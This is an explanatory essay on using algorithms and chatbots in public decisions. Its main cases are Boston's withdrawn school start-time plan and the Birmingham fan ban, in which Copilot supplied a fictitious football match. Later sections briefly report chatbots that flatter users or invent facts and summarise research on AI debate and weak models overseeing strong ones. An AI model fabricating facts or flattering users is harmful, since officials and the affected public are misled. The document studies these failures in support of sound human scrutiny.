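Boston faced this problem on a large scale. In 2016 its school district spent $120 million, more than a tenth of its budget, on busing nearly 30,000 students to school, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* in The Regulatory Review. To use each bus several times a morning, the district staggered school start times at about 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Parents and staff mostly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), but starting every school then would have required far more buses. The district also couldn't easily change one school's start time alone, because the same buses went on to serve other schools.

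Many teenagers had the earliest starts, although paediatricians recommend later ones. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m. and might walk home in the dark. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition for a better system, which offered $15,000 in prizes. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe two parts of the problem: estimating how each set of start times would affect transport costs, and reconciling those costs with the district's other objectives. Their algorithm was an optimisation program, which searches for the schedule that scores best on stated goals. Unlike a chatbot, it did not write its own account of the problem.

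Officials set the goals, which were later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for young children, suitable arrangements for students with special needs, lower costs and a fairer distribution of start times. They also considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but decided against making it a goal. That decision would be like setting w at or near 1 in the bus example.

| | Old schedule | Proposed schedule |
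|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | More than 94% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| Students starting between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time | 39% of white students; no other group had this as its commonest slot | About 54% of each major racial group |

The district expected to save up to $15 million a year by changing the start times of 84 per cent of its schools.

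The School Committee, the district's governing board, approved the plan on 6 December 2017. Families then learned that start times at seventeen elementary schools would shift by two hours or more, and that some children who had started at 9:30 would start at 7:15. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and protesters filled a committee meeting with signs such as "Students are not widgets". A mother of five told the meeting that she already couldn't afford after-school care and asked who would pay for it (WGBH, 2017). Michelle Wu, president of the city council, wanted no school's start time to shift by more than an hour in a year and threatened to vote against the schools' budget.

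On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan. He said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials intended, according to Associated Press (2017).

#### A process that failed families

Before the vote, the district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff and held 17 community meetings, Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). But it mostly asked what they wanted in general and did not make clear how the changes would affect particular schools. Parents could support more sleep for teenagers without knowing that their own six-year-old would start school at 7:15. The competition did not call for a tool that let families try out different goals, and families had no special procedure for challenging the result.

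Officials also did not define what they meant by a fair schedule. Goodman distinguishes several meanings, and the plan did well on some and badly on another.

| What fairness might require | How the plan did |
|---|---|
| Each racial group gets an equal share of the best start times | Well, with about 54 per cent of each group |
| Each racial group bears an equal share of the changes | Well, according to the district's own analysis |
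| Start times suit what different families need and can cope with | Badly, according to civil rights groups |

In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP (a national civil rights organisation) and two other groups argued that the same change would harm parents of colour more, because they more often had low-paid, inflexible jobs and would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or pay someone else to. One parent calculated that after-school care for two children at a local YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. An earlier finish would have meant paying for more hours.

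The groups also said that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8 or after 9, the unpopular times. This is compatible with the district's 54 per cent, which covered students of all ages. A group's good average could therefore hide a bad result for its youngest members. But the statement did not give the share under the old schedule, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how many young children the plan would have made worse off.

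#### A protest that kept an unequal schedule

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, co-signed a newspaper article against the plan and later had second thoughts. The MIT team showed him a photograph of protesters who were nearly all white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes the old start times as unfair mostly to lower-income families, and many of the changes as "biased" against privileged ones. He suspects that families who liked their new times paid less attention. WBUR (2017) found many high school students and parents celebrating online, but this put less pressure on the mayor than a crowded meeting did.

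The photograph is weak evidence about the thousands of people who signed a petition. Parents with evening jobs can't easily attend a meeting, whichever side they are on, and civil rights groups also opposed the plan, so not all of its critics were defending a privilege. The figures on start times are better evidence for Ito's reading. Under the old schedule, most secondary students began at or before 8 a.m. and white students had an advantage. The withdrawal changed neither.

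Ito also believes that people would have preferred the new schedule if they had understood its goals, though he doubts that privileged families would have voluntarily given up times that suited them. Nobody tested this. Goodman thinks the change may have been unacceptable to too many families, however well officials explained it.

Both readings are largely right. The old schedule was unfair, and the district gave families little opportunity to amend its replacement, though they could defeat it. Chang did promise adjustments by mid-January, but withdrew the plan a week later. The civil rights groups had not wanted the old schedule back. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, they still supported later start times for high schools, as long as the change disrupted students' jobs and families less, and they asked for a fuller assessment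 of fairness.

The district might have done more to compensate families. After-school care at one elementary school cost $325 a month per child, or $3,250 over ten months. At that price, savings of $15 million would have covered about 4,600 children, though earlier finishes would have raised the price and so reduced the number covered. Officials had said they would spend the savings in classrooms. That was a respectable use of the money, but it left the families who lost most to bear the burden of a change that benefited everyone.

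### San Francisco and Las Vegas

Boston kept the algorithm's bus routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. K-12 Dive reports that the city also continued working with the MIT researchers. Two of them, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, then helped San Francisco change the start times of its 133 schools in 2021. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, a simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They gave officials a spreadsheet where they could tick requirements and see the best schedules that met them.

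San Francisco's new school start times saved more than $5 million a year. In a later survey of nearly 28,000 people, most elementary school families and staff favoured the new times, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the association that published the research. This is encouraging, but the support may not be due entirely to the spreadsheet. State law required later starts for older students, and the schools were teaching online when the district chose the new times, so families had less of a routine to lose. A majority can also approve of a schedule that is very hard on a few people, as 900 of the 1,000 bus passengers might.

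Language models may soon replace the spreadsheet. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say in *Let's Have a Conversation* that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded. They tested chatbots that help someone choose a school schedule through conversation. Their simplified problem had ten schools and three possible start times, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. Instead of people, they used language models to play principals, parents and officials, each with hidden preferences that a formula could score. Conversation led to the best possible schedule by that score 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent after a single exchange.

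The score reflects the preferences of whoever is talking to the chatbot. If a principal mainly wants to spare her own school an early start, a perfect result for her may mean an early start for another school. Nine other principals with equally good chatbots would each favour a different schedule. The experiment shows that a chatbot can become much better at finding out what one person wants, but not how to settle a conflict between that person and everyone else.

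In the autumn of 2026, the Clark County School District in Las Vegas moved start times at most of its high schools from 7:00 to 8:30 and at its middle schools from 8:00 to 7:30 (Valley, 2026, *Are schools hitting snooze on an easy academic boost?*). The district has nearly 100,000 high school students and more than 60,000 in middle school, so adding up the minutes as in the bus example gives a gain of roughly 7 million minutes a day. But Kyla Wahlstrom, a researcher with almost three decades of work on school schedules, expected the change to be hard on middle school students who had entered puberty, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New CCSD start times to help high schoolers most, middle schoolers least*. Age groups that share a limited number of buses will have this conflict whether a person or an algorithm draws up the schedule.

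### Questions to ask about a proposal

Boston's plan looked different depending on what people compared it with and how they grouped the students. A few questions, asked in roughly this order, would reveal similar differences in most proposals.

1. **Compared with what?** A proposal can be better than the present arrangement and worse than an option that nobody costed. Cutting route 14 may look sensible next to doing nothing but not next to raising parking charges. In Boston, an obvious comparison was a schedule that moved no school by more than an hour. Ito says the MIT team could have added limits to rule out extreme cases, such as schools that would finish at 1:30. Families could not judge whether the harshest changes were necessary unless they knew what such limits would cost.

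2. **Which groups gain and which lose?** Boston's averages by race left out the difference between a teenager and a six-year-old of the same race. The council should likewise separate night workers from day workers, and people with cars from people without. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, because anyone who divides passengers in enough ways will find a division that makes the plan look fair, or unfair.

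3. **How large is the harm to each person, and can anyone undo it?** The council can restore a bus route next year, but a nurse who resigned because she couldn't get to work may not get her job back. A three-month trial limits such harm only if it ends before people have to make decisions of that kind. Severe or permanent harm needs a better justification than a small, temporary loss, even when the totals are equal.

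4. **Who is missing from the data?** A count of evening passengers omits people who gave up on the bus because it often came late. In Boston, Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* complained that high school students had not had a say. A youth programme then asked three dozen of them, and all opposed the later hours, partly because they had jobs or collected younger siblings. So small a group can't speak for the city's teenagers, many of whom were pleased, but it identified a cost that sleep research and bus records would not reveal.

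5. **Who gains if the leader adopts the AI system?** After Boston, Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, developed software for school transport and was in talks with almost 30 districts, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. A developer's interest in sales doesn't make a proposal wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else check the predicted savings. Leaders can gain too, because "the machine says so" is a convenient answer to critics, although it did not work for long in Boston.

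These questions don't produce a verdict. Two councillors can agree on every answer and still disagree about how much the nurse's 45 minutes should count. They would at least be disagreeing about the right thing, and the nurse could see which of them had voted to make her journey longer. (How opponents can challenge the answers belongs to the discussion of scrutiny and debate.)

### Formal impact assessments

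Some governments now require organisations to answer such questions in writing before they use an AI system. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for most uses the Act lists as high-risk. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants would normally be exempt.

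Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the organisations it covers to describe how, for how long and how often they will use an AI system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm those groups might suffer. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator, but they don't need its approval. The article doesn't require them to compare the system with other ways of reaching the same goal, or to say who profits from the purchase.

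The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027, so there is no record yet of its effects. Like the Act's right to an explanation, it would not cover the council's bus cuts or a schedule like Boston's. A proposal that affects thousands of people, each a little differently, can therefore go ahead without the assessment that a decision about one person's benefits would require.

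Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and the government has revised it several times since. It covers federal departments that use software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people or businesses, such as whether to grant a permit. It does not cover cities or private companies. Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's purpose, design, data and likely effects, including how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The answers add up to a score, which determines how many safeguards the department needs.

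| Level | Score, as a share of the maximum | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and difficult to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible |

A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for reducing risk may deduct 15 per cent from its system's score. A score of 54 per cent would then drop to about 46 per cent, moving the system from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where software may make it. But the department's own staff answer the assessment questions, and they have a motive to describe their precautions generously.

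Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can dispute them. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the assessments change decisions, because the published form doesn't show what the department would have done without the assessment. Assessing a system already in use can lead to better safeguards, but it comes late for deciding whether to build the system. Canada's immigration department, for example, began using data analysis to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, before the directive took effect.

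The cases described so far give mixed evidence. Boston's officials carried out an equity analysis and, according to Goodman, recognised that change might be especially hard for lower-income families. They went ahead, and Chang used the analysis to defend the plan. In Amsterdam, several reviewers approved Smart Check based on its design, and the city stopped it only when a pilot on real applications showed bias. These are only two cases, and neither fell under the European or Canadian rules, but they suggest that an assessment is more likely to change a decision if it measures results and someone with the power to stop the project is willing to act on them.

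Before the assessment starts, a council could commit, for example, to keeping route 14 if more than ten night workers have no other way home. Officials would then have to count those workers, and councillors who later decided that eleven was acceptable would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

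## How to test an AI proposal through scrutiny and debate

Scrutiny here means a check that can change the decision. A promise to keep route 14 if more than ten night workers need it restrains the council only if someone other than the officials who want the saving checks the count, and if a count of eleven stops the cut. The checker must be able to see the evidence and send the proposal back while there is still time to choose another option.

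A signed approval can look much the same from outside whether or not anyone scrutinized the proposal. A manager may read a briefing and sign it. Helming and Marsh call formal approval without meaningful review "rubber-stamping". One sign of it is that the manager can't name any alternative framing that anyone considered. Her signature has some value because residents know whom to blame. But if she would have signed whatever the briefing contained, her signature is no evidence that the briefing is sound.

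To tell the two apart, we have to know what would have happened to a bad proposal, and people rarely find out. In Birmingham they did, because in the autumn of 2025 a police report included a football match that never took place, and nobody who handled the report noticed.

### The Birmingham match

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in a European competition. Three weeks earlier, the city's Safety Advisory Group had advised Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets, as West Midlands Police had recommended. The city council convenes the group, which included police, council officials and councillors. The council is formally responsible for the result because it issues the ground's safety certificate.

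The police had reason to worry, because they had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves", and a terrorist had attacked a synagogue in Manchester on 2 October. Even so, they had at first planned for away fans to attend. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, the police changed their minds because of their assessment of the disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024.

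Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, explained in a letter to the committee how the imaginary match against West Ham got into the police's plans. On 5 September, an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom, and it gave this match as the answer. The result was emailed to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, who noted it in his plan. The intelligence manager repeated it at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September, and it appeared in the written report that the police gave the advisory group on 24 October. A quick check of West Ham's past results would have exposed the error at any time in those seven weeks.

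There were other errors. In his letter *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), writing as head of the police inspectorate, listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, including these.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200 |
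| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### How much Copilot mattered

The false match probably did little to bring about the ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October after spoken police briefings, which Cooke found were not materially inaccurate, apart from one remark about flags. The West Ham match reached the group eight days later. The written report came after the decision, so it can't have been the basis for it, although an investigation update from the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) says the report "underpinned" the ban. The group kept the ban when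 it met again on 24 October for what its chair called a fresh consideration, and the report may have contributed to that outcome.

According to the Home Affairs Committee, AI played a larger part. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. A senior officer had put some of this material in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, before the decision. If the committee is right, Copilot contributed to the argument for the ban, not just to a detail of the club's history.

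Even then, officers could have corrected it, because they had reviewed official Dutch reports that made clear the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. His list supports this, since seven of the eight inaccuracies made the fans or the disorder look worse than the evidence did, and the eighth was the West Ham match. Honest mistakes would presumably have gone in both directions, although Cooke chose which inaccuracies to list.

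The police also consulted unevenly. They spoke to the Community Security Trust, a national charity that protects British Jews, but its representative warned them that he did not speak for Jews in Birmingham and that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban. It said it had wanted to respect the High Holy Days, but Cooke did not accept this because the force had missed opportunities before and during them. Meanwhile, officers told the advisory group that Jewish community groups were among those who had raised concerns about the match.

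The force heard much more from other residents than from local Jews. Guildford maintained that the force contacted mosques for communication and reassurance, and that it met Muslim representatives on 16 October, after the group had decided. But the Home Affairs Committee found that feedback from Muslim and Christian representatives had reached the group. By not asking local Jews, the police lost their best chance to hear from people who didn't object to the match and might have questioned how the fans were described.

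These faults need different remedies. The force has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban would have prevented the West Ham error, but officers who had made up their minds could have exaggerated the Dutch reports without Copilot. Checking every fact against its source would have caught both the West Ham error and the one about the canal, but it would not have shown what Birmingham's Jews thought.

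### An advisory group that relied on the police

On 9 October, the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" because there had been some challenge to the idea of a ban. She received the letter with the doubtful claims about Amsterdam. After the group had decided and the public had objected, she asked for a written report that people could rely on heavily, and received the one that mentioned the West Ham match.

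A team asked for more support for its recommendation will usually find some. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group had accepted the ban on so little evidence that it had to ask for justification afterwards. In the Committee's view, this gave the police a chance to strengthen their case until some of it was false. The chair could have asked what counted against the ban, or had someone call the police in Amsterdam. The Sunday Times spoke to the Dutch police and reported their doubts in November, more than two weeks after the match.

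Cooke is kinder to the group. He notes that the police representatives at its meetings were unusually numerous and senior, and pressed their case so firmly that members had little choice but to agree. Both views seem right. The members lacked the standing to challenge the police about public order, but they could still have looked up the public record of what had happened in Amsterdam.

It was also hard to find anyone who would take responsibility for the ban. The police and the council had both approved it, but each could describe it as mainly the other's decision. The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, told MPs that it was not a decision of West Midlands Police. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council's leader agreed with the committee that the police were the "key drivers", though he accepted that the council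 had work to do too.

### What the chief constable told MPs

Guildford could not account for the imaginary match either. On 1 December, he told the committee it came from "social media scraping" and not from an AI search. On 6 January, he said the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. According to his letter, he learned about Copilot on 9 January, and corrected his evidence three days later.

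The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the chief constable had not intentionally misled it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and whoever knew about it had not told him at first. But the committee found a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in him. He answered the same question wrongly twice, five weeks apart, and people inside the force already knew the correct answer by his second appearance. Without a record of how staff used AI, a leader can sincerely give a wrong answer about it.

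On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in him, the first time in two decades that a home secretary had said this of a police chief, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). He retired two days later and blamed a "political and media frenzy", as The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports.

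Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation, although critics had accused the force of worse than carelessness. The evidence also did not suggest that political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers. The Home Affairs Committee agreed about antisemitism, but it could not determine whether political pressure had caused the ban, because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

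The police conduct investigation is unfinished. By 26 August 2026, the IOPC had told five people that they were under investigation. It thought three of them, including Guildford, might have committed gross misconduct. Another of the three is a staff member alleged to have used AI to find information that was false, and to have done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has made no finding against anyone, and telling someone they are under investigation does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

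### AlgorithmWatch's procedure

Helming and Marsh published a procedure in June 2026 for officials, politicians and advisers who use chatbots to inform decisions. It has seven steps.

1. **Decide whether the procedure applies.** It does if the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests come first, the account of causes, the options or the justification. Copying figures from documents into a table would usually not count. In case of doubt, the team should assume that it applies.
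2. **Name an owner.** One person who is doing the work answers for how the team uses the chatbot and what it accepts. The team also chooses somebody else to check.
3. **Prepare both people.** They learn what to look out for, such as answers that flatter the user or discount an argument because of who made it.
4. **Challenge the answers.** The owner asks again for a different audience or from another point of view, and consults experts and ordinary literature that the chatbot did not select.
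5. **Keep a short record.** It covers what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other framings it considered.
6. **Have the second person check the record.** If the challenges had no real effect where one was needed, the work goes back.
7. **Review the procedure from time to time.** The team looks through a sample of its work for gaps that keep recurring, such as a group that nobody mentions unless someone asks.

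Helming and Marsh illustrate the steps with the invented briefing on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, the official lists who has a stake in the problem, what they want and where their interests conflict, and sends the list to the manager who will check the work. Later additions are marked, which makes it easy to find out what the chatbot changed. If the council's official had written "fares, parking charges, fewer buses" on such a list, her manager could have seen that two of the three were missing from the chatbot's answer.

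The list doesn't help if nobody thinks of parking charges. So the manager also plans to ask a panel of experts for their own proposals before showing them the shortlist for comment.

Helming and Marsh report no trial of the procedure, and the scenes in which it works are fictional. A trial would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could give forty teams the same briefing task and the same chatbot, teach half of them the procedure, and count how many teams in each half noticed an important option the chatbot left out. They should also compare how many hours the teams in each half spent on the task.

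The Birmingham case shows a weak point in the first step. An officer who asks Copilot for the date of an old football match might reasonably decide that the procedure does not apply, because he is only looking up a fact. The guidelines do tell users to verify data that a chatbot copies from documents, but they are mainly about framing. People may also not realise that they are using AI. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, quotes the lawyer James Arrowsmith as saying that AI has "crept under the radar" through search engines and browser plug-ins. It would be useful to have a separate rule that requires a named source, which somebody has opened, for every fact that supports a recommendation.

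### Swap tests

In a swap test, the official changes one feature of a prompt that should make no difference and checks whether the answer changes. She could ask for two briefings on the bus cuts, one for a motorists' association and one for a passengers' group. Some differences would be reasonable because the groups care about different things, but both briefings should give the same estimated saving and the same number of people without another way home. In a source swap, she would ask the chatbot to rate the same argument under two names, or under none, and compare the ratings.

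A single swap proves little because chatbots can give different answers to an identical prompt. Suppose a chatbot recommends cutting route 14 half the time, whatever the audience. The two versions will then disagree by luck in half of all single swaps:

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

The official can ask each version five times in a few minutes. If the answer is "cut" every time for the motorists and never for the passengers, luck is a poor explanation. If both answers were equally likely each time, the chance of so complete a split in either direction would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

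An answer can pass a swap test without being neutral. A chatbot that never mentions parking charges will leave them out for both audiences, so the two answers will match. Swap tests detect only influence that depends on the feature the official chose to change, so they can complement a list drawn up beforehand but can't replace it.

### Arguing against the plan on purpose

Organisations had ways of producing disagreement long before chatbots existed. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the plan without having to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed for business planning in 1969, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate.

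A devil's advocate might point out that the council counted route 14's passengers in August, when the hospital had fewer staff on duty. That could save the bus, but the list would still contain only cuts. A group practising dialectical inquiry would replace the assumption behind the list, that the buses cost too much, with a contrary one, perhaps that motorists pay too little. That assumption readily suggests parking charges as an option. Dialectical inquiry therefore seems better when the danger is a missing option, although it takes more work.

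Experiments support both methods to a degree. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared them with ordinary consensus in groups working on a business case. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out good assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their groups' decisions. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, devil's advocacy did better than simply taking an expert's advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent.

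Dissent works better when people mean it. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed prompted more and better solutions than someone playing the part. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined people's preference for information that supports what they already think, the problem Cooke identified in Birmingham. Groups whose members truly disagreed searched for information in a more balanced way, and a devil's advocate helped less. A colleague assigned to argue against a plan knows that everyone expects her to stop when the exercise ends. Inviting someone from Birmingham's Jewish community would probably have helped the police more than ordering an officer to object.

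### AI systems as critics and debaters

Real opponents are not always available at short notice, so researchers have tried using AI systems as opponents instead. The results are fairly good when the question has a factual answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When weaker language models judged instead, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent.

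The comparison with no help overstates the value of debate, because any information about the story is better than none. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, made a stricter comparison using human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used models as judges and also found debate better than a single adviser of this kind. But debate beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On other tasks the results were mixed.

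Politically disputed claims are a harder test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge factual claims about Covid-19. Participants did about 10 per cent better after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from one adviser. Those who began with mainstream views gained more than sceptics.

An AI critic can also work without an opponent. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to find faults in computer code written by other models. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human programmers in 63 per cent of cases where the faults occurred naturally. The model also reported faults that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real faults as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

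*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024) describes the experiment closest to the council's situation. Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave small groups an AI recommendation and a chatbot that objected either to the recommendation or to the group's majority view. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the chatbot argued against it, and people did not usually find the work much harder.

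All these tasks had right answers, so the results are of little help in a debate over whether the nurse's journey matters more than the motorists' parking. But the quotations in the story experiment suggest how a council might use an AI critic. The critic would have to cite a checkable source for each objection, and an official would check the source before passing the objection on.

### When the same model criticises itself

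The easiest way to get criticism of a proposal is to ask the chatbot that wrote it. The official types "What is wrong with this plan?" and gets five objections in ten seconds. If one of them is that August was a bad month to count passengers, she can check whether that is true, so the source of the objection doesn't matter. But if the chatbot finds nothing serious, she may mistake that for an independent second opinion.

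Suppose the chatbot leaves an important option off one list in five. If an independent checker also overlooks such an option one time in five, both will miss it in only 4 per cent of cases:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

But the chatbot may leave parking charges out of its criticism for the same reason it left them out of its list. If it misses the same things both times, the omission remains in 20 per cent of cases, and the official is more confident than before.

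In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. It sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89 after two. Newer models that reason at length catch more of their own mathematical mistakes, so these figures are out of date as a measure of ability. The experiment still shows that a model can change its answer under questioning for no good reason. When a model does this, its objections are also weak evidence that something is wrong.

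A model may criticise its own proposal poorly partly because it treats its own words more leniently. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models that did not reason at length by planting errors in their answers. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. It may therefore help to paste the proposal into a new conversation and present it as someone else's work. This removes one source of leniency, but the model's knowledge of buses still comes from the same material.

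A different company's model is a better choice, but the council learns more from a bus driver, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, and the more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

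### What scrutiny costs

Every check takes time, and someone is usually waiting for the decision. Fans need to book flights, for example. The advisory group in Birmingham met on 16 October partly because Aston Villa had asked for an earlier date, and this left the police less time to consult anyone. If a council spends four months testing proposed bus cuts, it has to keep paying for the buses during that time.

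Scrutiny can do more harm when it comes late than when it comes early. British government officials knew by 8 October that a ban on the fans was likely, but ministers objected publicly, and only after the group had announced it. The Home Affairs Committee found that this raised tension around the match without getting the fans in. Policing the match cost an estimated £2 million even though the fans stayed away. If the government had privately offered money and officers in the week before the decision, the group might have decided differently.

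Ritual compliance, where officials complete the checks without really scrutinising the proposal, is harder to notice. An official with a deadline can run one swap test and write "alternative framings considered". She can also have the chatbot write the record of how she challenged it. Helming and Marsh want the second person to look for real effects, but that person has deadlines too. An organisation can test whether the checks work by occasionally planting a mistake in a briefing, such as a bus route that doesn't exist, and seeing whether anyone sends it back. It can also count how often checks lead to changes. If a manager has approved fifty briefings in a row without altering one, her staff may be excellent, but her approvals don't show that she would have stopped a bad briefing.

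Open debate also favours people with spare time or strong feelings, as Boston's school meetings showed. One of the Birmingham councillors on the advisory group had appeared in a video promoting a petition to cancel the match. She did not declare this at the first meeting she attended, where she called some Maccabi fans "thugs". The Home Affairs Committee wants the government to keep elected politicians off such groups.

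Excluding councillors would remove a source of pressure, but it would also remove people residents can vote out from a group whose main failing was not standing up to the police. Requiring members to declare their interests and to withdraw if they have campaigned on the issue, as this councillor eventually did, seems enough. It is more important to seek out the people who are absent. For the buses, someone would need to go to the hospital at the end of the night shift, because the nurses will be asleep when the council meets.

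### Matching scrutiny to the stakes

Checks take a lot of resources, and people stop taking them seriously when there are too many, so leaders should save the demanding ones for decisions that could do serious harm and would be hard to undo. The inspectorate's full report of September 2026 similarly recommends a national risk matrix with a threshold above which a local event becomes a regional or national matter, according to Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events*. The table applies this idea to AI proposals.

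| Decision | If it goes wrong | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording a notice at a bus stop | Someone corrects it the next day | The author rereads it | Nothing |
| Trying a new timetable for three months | Some people are late, and the old timetable can return | A named owner, facts traced to their sources, swap tests and a second person's check | A count of stranded passengers after a few weeks |
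| Closing a bus route or a warehouse for good | People lose jobs that they may not get back | All of that, plus a rival plan with its costs worked out and a hearing for those affected before the list is final | A review on a fixed date, with money set aside for a reversal |
| Barring a group of people from a single event | Nobody can give them the event back | All of that, plus an outside body that gathers some of the evidence itself | A correction of the record and of the rules |

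Birmingham belongs in the last row of the table but got roughly the scrutiny of the second. A decision that is harder to reverse doesn't always have higher stakes. A small fee that the council can never refund may need less attention than a three-month trial in which a nurse loses her job.

Officials will be tempted to put their own proposals in a category that gets lighter checks. Anyone who stands to lose from a proposal should be able to request a stricter check by naming a fact that seems wrong or an option that seems to be missing. Well-organised groups will use this more than others. A council can offset that by also picking a few minor decisions at random for full scrutiny, which would show what the ordinary checks miss.

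Police Professional reports that the inspectorate also recommended that members of advisory groups declare where they have used AI, and that people always verify what it produces. Declaring AI use would have prevented Guildford's two wrong answers. How well verification works depends on what people check the output against. An officer who was sure about the Maccabi fans might have read the Copilot material carefully and found that it confirmed what he already believed.

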